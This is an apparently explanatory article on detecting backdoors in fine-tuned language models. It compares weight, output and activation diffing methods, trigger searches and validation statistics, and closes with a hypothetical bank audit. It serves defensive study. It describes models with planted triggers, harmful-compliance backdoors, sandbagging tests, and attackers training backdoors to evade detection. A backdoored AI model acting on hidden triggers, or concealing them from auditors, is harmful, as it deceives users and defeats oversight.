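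Two later versions are designed to reduce the noise. The R-lens, from the post *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers*, changes how the derivatives pass backwards through the network, so that errors build up less. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, also modifies the backward pass. It then sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight matrices with weights that may be negative. Those weights come from test questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to answer "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", a model must first identify the organ as the heart. A cluster gets more weight if its matrix helps the lens show "heart".

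The J-lens and the J++-lens each reduce to one matrix per layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues always use the base model's lens, so one fit is enough for all fine-tunes of that base, and no triggered prompt is needed.

### The ranks

The table gives the position of the best target word in each method's combined list. ΔW is the weight difference.

| Method | Fixed reply | Whales | Harmful compliance, full | Harmful compliance, LoRA |
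|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔW, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 11 | 14 |
| ΔW, J-lens | 24 | 43 | 14 | 15 |
| ΔW, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 1,540 | 6,568 |
| ADL, Patchscope | 932 | 107 | 1,858 | 6,131 |
| ADL, J-lens | 166 | 22 | 4,389 | 18,492 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 105 | 2 | 3,731 | 23,906 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 | 895 | 16,100 |

The weight difference with the J++-lens ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where its highest-ranked word of criticism came 20th and Diff Mining's came 116th. For classical music, Diff Mining came first again and the weight difference came fourth.

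The count of 11 depends slightly on the formula. Replacing 60 with 10 in the denominator favours words that do very well at a few layers. The Musk word then rises to seventh, which puts all 12 settings in the top ten. But 60 is a common default that the researchers didn't tune, so 11 is the fairer figure.

Diff Mining needs no access to either model's internals, and it did as well as any other method on three of the six ordinary backdoors. Someone who suspects a fixed phrase or a recurring subject could reasonably start with it.

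Oddly, the plain J-lens made the weight difference worse in all four columns, although it usually helped at individual layers. The target's median rank over the layers improved from 48 to 7 for the whale backdoor, and the median improved in 10 of the 12 settings. But the lens also raised the same unrelated words at many layers, so summing over layers moved those words up the ranking. The J++-lens mostly avoided this problem and beat the logit lens in all 12 settings.

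For ADL, the two lenses helped with the fixed reply and the whales but hurt with harmful compliance. The scoring may partly explain the poor results on harmful compliance. Diff Mining counts only words that the fine-tuning made more likely, and ADL reads its difference in only one direction, from the base to the suspect. If the backdoor made refusal words less likely, they should rank near the bottom of such lists. Several of the LoRA ranks are far worse than the roughly 4,500 expected by chance. The weight method reads each direction both ways, so it would pick up refusal words whether they became more or less likely. Adding a list of the words that became less likely would be simple and would test Diff Mining more fairly.

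A list can also be hard to interpret even when it ranks the right word highly. With the J++-lens, the weight difference for the whale model began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "who", so the one meaningful word stands out. ADL with the same lens ranked "whale" second, but the words around it included "Houston", "Atlanta", "Washington" and "Exxon", and a reader might well have looked for something about American cities and oil. Diff Mining's list had "whale" at the top, followed by "whipped", "whisper" and "Whitney". The tokeniser often splits "whales" into "wh" and "ales", which is probably why so many words beginning with "wh" ranked highly.

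In tests on the second versions of the backdoors and two more variants of the whale model, output and activation comparison missed some backdoors and weight comparison missed others. No single method caught both kinds, so an auditor who has the weights should run at least one method of each type.

### What the matched controls changed

The table compares each backdoored model with its matched control, using the best weight method.

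| Backdoor | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales | 1 | 2,099 |
| Classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 |

The results in the first four rows are very clear. The Musk control is perhaps the most convincing, because its outputs are about Musk as often as the backdoored model's and differ only in their sentiment towards him. The word ranked 20th, outside the first ten, but it is specific to the backdoor.

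The last row is a failure despite the perfect rank. Refusal words rank almost as high for a harmless model that refuses every harmful request, with or without the trigger, as for the model that has learned to stop refusing. The method therefore detected the fine-tuning, not the backdoor. This is probably partly because each direction is read with both signs, so the list can show that training changed something about refusal but not whether the model now refuses more or less.

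Petrowitsch and colleagues discount one of their 11 successes for this reason. The second version of the LoRA model, with a rank of 3, seems open to the same objection, which would leave nine. The full fine-tune is borderline. The gap between ranks 7 and 44 might be real, but nobody has measured how much such ranks vary when only the random seed changes.

Diff Mining gave a worse result on the full fine-tune, where it ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model. An auditor checking both models for signs of tampering with refusals would have suspected the harmless control.

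### Searching the weights for the trigger

Everything so far looks for the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find the trigger, with the matrices that read from the residual stream instead of those that write into it. Let $\Delta W_r$ be the change in such a matrix and $h$ the vector it reads. The size of the change's effect is

$$\|\Delta W_r h\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 (v_i^\top h)^2,$$

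so the effect is largest when $h$ lies along the strongest input patterns $v_i$. Training builds those patterns out of the vectors that the matrix read during fine-tuning, and gives more weight to vectors that mattered for the answer. In a backdoored model, the trigger decides the answer, so its vector should feature prominently.

The search puts each token of the vocabulary into a short prompt and runs the suspect model on it. At each of the first eight layers, it measures how closely the token's vector lines up with each pattern, compared with the rest of the vocabulary, and keeps the best match. It then averages these scores over the layers. The residual stream in early layers still mostly encodes the current token, which makes those layers suitable for this search but unsuitable for the other methods.

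| Backdoor | Trigger's rank in the backdoored model | Trigger's rank in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 811 | 106 |
| Whales | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

For the last four models, a trigger word ranks first or second out of 72,558. When random directions replaced the real ones, the ranks for the six models ranged from 3,388 to 19,410, so chance does not explain the high ranks in the table.

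As before, the trigger ranks just as high in the control column, where the model was trained on the trigger with only normal answers. The search shows which words the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning. For the Musk model, the list starts with "Musk", "Elon", "Tesla" and "SpaceX" and continues with "Trump", "Zuckerberg" and "Buffett", as one would expect from training prompts about other public figures. The classical-music list likewise has "Beatles" among the composers.

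For the fixed-reply and whale backdoors, the search instead ranked words from the behaviour highest ("hate" and "whale"). The matrices also process the answers during training, and the same few words appear in every triggered answer.

An older kind of search passed the control test on only one of the six models. It appends each token in turn to three clean prompts and measures how much the token changes the suspect's first answer token relative to the base model. For the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model, the trigger ranked second, compared with 19,424th in the control. The failure on the whale model is unsurprising because the whales appear only after the first sentence of an answer. Testing the top candidates from the weight search on clean prompts, and reading the whole answers, would combine the strengths of the two searches.

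### Seeds, target words and the share of poisoned data

All of these results come from one model family at one size, with one training run per model. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise readers to treat differences of a few ranks as ties. The three methods that score 2 or 3 on the fixed reply are therefore tied, but the gap between 1 and 23,906 on LoRA compliance is surely a real difference.

The number of lists per layer also matters. The plain weight difference ranked "hate" 11,716th with one list per layer, seventh with two and third with 16. An auditor who reads only one sign of the strongest direction can miss a backdoor word that ranks near the top of the list for the other sign.

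The researchers also needed the trigger and a matched control to choose their target words. This is legitimate for comparing methods, but a real auditor has only the lists and has to pick out the revealing word without knowing beforehand which word it is.

The most serious limitation is probably that between 20% and 50% of the training examples in these models carried the backdoor. In a large commercial fine-tune the share could be far smaller, and the four strongest directions of each matrix would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. The study did not test how quickly the ranks fall as the poisoned share shrinks.

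## From a measured difference to a confirmed hidden behaviour

A high-ranking word, a bright corner in an attribution map or an unusual noise curve gives the auditor something to test. It becomes a finding once the auditor has named a possible trigger and behaviour, shown that the trigger causes the behaviour in the suspect but not in the reference or a matched control, and repeated the result on inputs not used in the search.

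### Testing a candidate trigger

The auditor runs both models with and without the candidate. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be how often the suspect shows the behaviour with and without it, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ the same rates for the reference. The effect specific to the suspect is

$$E = (s_1 - s_0) - (r_1 - r_0).$$

Suppose the word "hypothetically" raises the share of harmful requests that the suspect answers from 5% to 45%, and raises the base model's share from 5% to 43%. Then $E$ is only 2 percentage points, and the auditor has found a jailbreak, a wording that gets around the refusals of both models, rather than a trigger.

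Without a reference, jailbreaks and triggers are hard to tell apart. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and searched a range of them for the trigger. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the real trigger, to about 150 test prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often the hidden behaviour appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. But in one setting with Llama-3.1-8B, half of the unrelated tokens made the model answer at least 53% of harmful requests. In another, 97% of the random tokens changed the output of a version of Qwen3-4B that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, so the trigger's first place there was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high success rate shows that a behaviour can be elicited, but does not show that anyone planted a trigger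 for it.

They also propose a way to distinguish planted triggers from jailbreak-like tokens without a reference. They measure how strongly the model's internal refusal signal is tied to its weights for an input containing the candidate, then divide this by the value for the same input without it. The ratio was 0.80 or below for most planted triggers and above 0.80 for most jailbreak-like tokens. The paper sets the cut-off at 0.70 when it describes the method but at 0.80 in its results, so an auditor should first choose a cut-off using other models.

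A real search would be harder than this one, because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger in the pool and added each candidate at the position used in training. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 contains a given one-token trigger only 24% of the time, and there are ten billion possible two-token triggers. Comparing the suspect model with its base model, for example with the weight search by Petrowitsch and colleagues, can shorten the list of candidates, but the auditor still has to try each one.

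A long search also turns up candidates that succeed by chance. If each of 24,000 useless tokens had a 5% chance of success on every prompt, the best of them would typically succeed on about 20 of 150 prompts, or 13%. On 150 new prompts, its expected success rate would be 5%.

The new prompts should include terms closely related to the candidate trigger, because a trigger can be broader than the words in the training data. In one model, Hughes and colleagues trained the backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. When the trigger is a subject rather than an inserted word, testing tokens one by one may miss it entirely, so the auditor has to vary what the prompts are about.

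### How many model pairs a validation needs

Before relying on a detector, the auditor should check that it does better than guessing on pairs where the answer is known. Suppose its true accuracy is $p$. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a detector that only guesses, and at least an 80% chance of recognising one that works (its power). On a bell curve, these requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations, and the number of pairs is approximately

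$$n = \left( \frac{1.645 \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842 \sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5} \right)^2.$$

For $p = 0.73$, the numerator is 0.823 + 0.374 = 1.197 and the denominator is 0.23, which gives 5.20² ≈ 27 pairs. The exact requirement is slightly higher, about 30 pairs, because the number of right answers must be whole. The detector then has to get at least 20 of the 30 right. Guessing does this 4.9% of the time, and a detector with an accuracy of 0.73 does it 84% of the time.

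For $p = 0.60$, the fraction is 1.235/0.10 and its square is about 152, so the validation needs about 150 pairs. Halving the distance between $p$ and 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

In the triangle exercise, which tested each method on 15 pairs, integrated gradients and the crosscoder had accuracies of 0.73 and 0.60. A detector needs 12 right answers out of 15 to pass at the 5% level. One with a true accuracy of 0.73 would pass only 39% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 0.60 only 9% of the time.

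The pairs should also vary in the ways that real suspect models might. Fifty pairs with the same red triangle as the trigger can show that a detector finds that triangle, but not that it finds other triggers. The evidence tends to be most limited for the largest models because they cost the most to train. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI had 504 test models in one of its rounds on text sentiment classification, but only 12 in its first round on large language models.

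### When backdoors are rare

Half of the networks in the triangle exercise had a backdoor, as did roughly half of the 19,264 models the TrojAI evaluators trained. An auditor checking models from a public website would probably expect a much smaller proportion to have one.

Suppose 1 suspect in 100 is bad, and a signal appears in 11 of 15 bad models and 4 of 15 harmless ones. It is then 11/4 = 2.75 times as likely in a bad model. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

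$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2.75 = 0.0278, \qquad \frac{0.0278}{1 + 0.0278} \approx 2.7\%.$$

Among 1,000 suspect models, the signal would appear in about 7 of the 10 bad models and in 264 of the 990 harmless ones. If someone rejected every model with the signal, 97% of the rejected models would be harmless.

To raise the probability to 50%, the signal would have to be 99 times as likely in a bad model as in a harmless one. A detector that catches 90% of bad models and flags 0.9% of harmless ones would just reach this ratio. But showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1% requires testing 299 harmless models without a false alarm. Five independent signals, each 2.75 times as likely in a bad model, would together raise the probability to 61%. Several methods applied to the same fine-tune are rarely independent, though, because they may all respond to the same harmless change.

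False positives were a problem in TrojAI even though half of the models were backdoored. Detectors often mistook ordinary misclassification for a backdoor, so the evaluators had to train accurate models that resisted adversarial examples to limit these errors.

### Choosing between two models and judging one

The calculation above still overstates how well integrated gradients works. Its 11 right answers came from a forced choice, in which the blue team only had to say which of two models had the higher score. An auditor with one suspect model needs a threshold for what counts as a high score, and "neither" is a possible answer.

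If the scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width, with means $d$ standard deviations apart, the two accuracies are

$$\text{forced choice} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{single model} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve below $z$ standard deviations. The second formula assumes that half of the models are poisoned and that the auditor knows the best threshold. A forced-choice accuracy of 0.73 corresponds to $d$ = 0.87 and a single-model accuracy of 0.67. The signal is then only about twice as likely in a bad model, and the probability in the previous example rises to 2.0% instead of 2.7%.

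The loss can be much larger when the two models in a pair share something that affects the score, such as their size. Suppose the clean models in ten pairs score 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and each poisoned partner scores one point more. Picking the higher-scoring model identifies the poisoned one in every pair. But no single threshold classifies more than 11 of the 20 models correctly, and guessing would get 10 right on average.

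*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that testers, who had to judge models one at a time, classified only one of five correctly. If every verdict was a choice between "underperforming" and "benign", coin flips would have done as badly or worse 19% of the time. With only five models, this result doesn't show even that the testers did worse than chance.

### Trying many settings

Balappanawar and colleagues recorded activations for their crosscoder at several places in the networks, before and after the operation that sets negative values to zero. They also tried several baselines for integrated gradients and compared results by colour channel and by class. Trying many options is a sensible way to explore a new problem, but the best score among them overstates how well the method works.

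Ten layers and ten classes, for example, give 100 possible rules. If all were useless and independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one identified 12 or more of 15 pairs correctly. To keep the overall chance of a false success at 5%, the auditor can require each rule to pass at the 0.05% level, which means identifying at least 14 of 15 pairs correctly. This correction is too strict when the rules overlap, as rules for neighbouring layers usually do.

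A cleaner solution is to decide on the rule before testing it. The auditor experiments freely on one set of models with known answers, then writes down every choice: the layer, the baseline, the number of steps, the noise levels, the class, the direction of the effect and the threshold. The auditor then tests that rule once on a second set of models with known answers. If the rule fails and the auditor changes it, the changed rule has to be tested on a new set.

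TrojAI enforced this separation. The evaluators released one set of models for development and kept another secret. Teams submitted finished detectors, and the evaluators ran them on their own machines without network access, so nobody could adjust a setting after seeing a secret model. The evaluators also ran the detectors on the released models to measure how much each had overfitted to them.

The auditor can still search every layer if clean models go through the same search. For each model, the auditor records only the highest score at any layer. A harmless suspect would score higher than all of 19 comparable clean models by chance 5% of the time, however many layers the search covers. To reduce that rate to 1%, the auditor needs 99 clean models.

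### A hypothetical audit from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants to use a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans. A vendor has fine-tuned a public language model with eight billion parameters and delivered the weights, but not the training data. The results below are invented.

Before looking at the suspect model, the auditor fine-tunes the same base model 19 times on public questions about banking, to see what harmless fine-tunes look like. The auditor also plants 20 different backdoors in other copies of the base model, to learn which ones the planned tests can find. Finally, the auditor sets aside some prompts for confirmation and writes down the plan, with its steps roughly in order of the resources they need.

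| Step | Work required | Result worth following up |
|---|---|---|
| Check the files and the base model | minutes | weights that don't match the stated base |
| Weight difference, read as words | no text | a word absent from the harmless models' lists |
| Diff Mining | 30,000 token positions | the same |
| Activation Difference Lens | 50,000 token positions | the same |
| Perplexity differencing | up to a million generated tokens | a repeated or out-of-place sentence |
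| Trigger search in the weights | one short prompt per token in the vocabulary | candidates to try on both models |
| An agent that questions both models | hours | a difference that holds on new prompts |
| Crosscoder | training a separate network | a feature that changes the answers |

The auditor runs the cheap weight, output and activation comparisons together, because a backdoor that escapes one kind may be visible to another.

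The auditor finds no problems with the files. For each word list, the auditor counts how many of the suspect's top 20 words appear in none of the 19 harmless models' top 100, and then does the same for each harmless model against all the others. "Mortgage", "lender" and "rate" appear in every model's lists. The suspect's Diff Mining list has three unique words, including "Halden", the name of a lender, and no harmless model has more than one. The weight difference also ranks "Halden" high.

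Ranking first out of 20 justifies investigating the model further but not rejecting it. Even if every bad model ranked first, this result would raise the probability that the model is bad only from 1% to 17%. The vendor's training data may also differ from the public questions in harmless ways.

The auditor finds nothing unusual with perplexity differencing. They then write 20 questions about loans around each of the 50 best candidates from the trigger search, and ask both the suspect and the base every question, which gives 2,000 answers. The suspect recommends Halden in 7 of the 20 answers for the word "holiday" and in at most one for each other candidate. The base never recommends it. Those seven questions are all about buying a holiday home, so the auditor hypothesises that questions about holiday-home loans trigger the recommendation.

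A colleague who has not seen these answers writes 100 new pairs of questions. The questions in each pair differ only in that one is about a holiday home and the other is about a main home.

| Model | Recommends Halden: holiday home | Main home |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 83 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Base | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| A harmless fine-tune | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The effect is (83 − 1) − (0 − 0) = 82 percentage points. That backdoors are rare matters much less now, because the auditor has observed the behaviour directly instead of inferring it from a weak signal. The auditor also asks about related subjects to find how far the trigger extends. The suspect recommends Halden in 40 of 100 answers about flats to rent out and in 2 of 100 about cars.

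The audit has confirmed a hidden behaviour, but it has not shown that anybody planted it. The vendor may have trained the model on Halden's own brochures about holiday homes. The bank should ask for the training data, and it has good reason not to use the model in the meantime.

### When to stop, and how to report finding nothing

The auditor should finish the planned steps even after confirming a finding, because the model may have more than one hidden behaviour. If the plan turns up nothing, the auditor should not keep adding tests until one is positive. An extra test is fine if the auditor reports it as an addition and confirms any finding on new prompts. Google DeepMind allowed its diffing agent to end an investigation by reporting that it had found no difference, and human auditors need the same option. More time doesn't guarantee success. *Diff Mining* notes that some teams failed after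 tens of hours of work in auditing games with a model that had 52 hidden biases.

Suppose the bank's audit had found nothing. "The model has no backdoor" would claim too much. A better report might read:

> We compared the model with its public base using the eight listed steps. No result fell outside the range we measured across 19 harmless fine-tunes. Using the same steps, we found 18 of the 20 backdoors we had planted in other copies. We saw no unexplained recommendation in the model's answers to 3,000 ordinary customer questions.

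Finding 18 of 20 planted backdoors is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 68%, and the rate applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. If the 3,000 questions are typical, the auditor can be 95% confident that unexplained recommendations appear in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary answers. With a million questions a year, that could still mean almost a thousand such answers. The 0.1% estimate also does not cover behaviour triggered by a password that only an attacker would type.

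The planted backdoors should include some that an attacker has tried to hide. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match the base model's activations and outputs on clean prompts, then measured whether the backdoors still worked. In all but the 8B model, whose general abilities collapsed, backdoors meant to make answers negative did so in about 68% of answers with the trigger and 3% of answers without it. Backdoors meant to switch off refusals mostly failed, working on about 9% of triggered prompts, compared with 39% when models were not trained to hide them. An attacker may therefore find some behaviours much easier to hide than others.

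Better tests cannot remove the uncertainty entirely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, so a clean report means only that the tests used found nothing. In the paper's strongest result, the malicious trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of network and not fine-tuned transformers, but Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk.

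The paper also discusses defences that don't depend on detection. A customer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer ran the algorithm correctly. Adding noise to every input can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the customer knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. A little extra training may not help, because some of the paper's backdoors survive it. Since the base model in the example is public, the bank could also obtain the vendor's data, check it and repeat the fine-tune with its own random seed.
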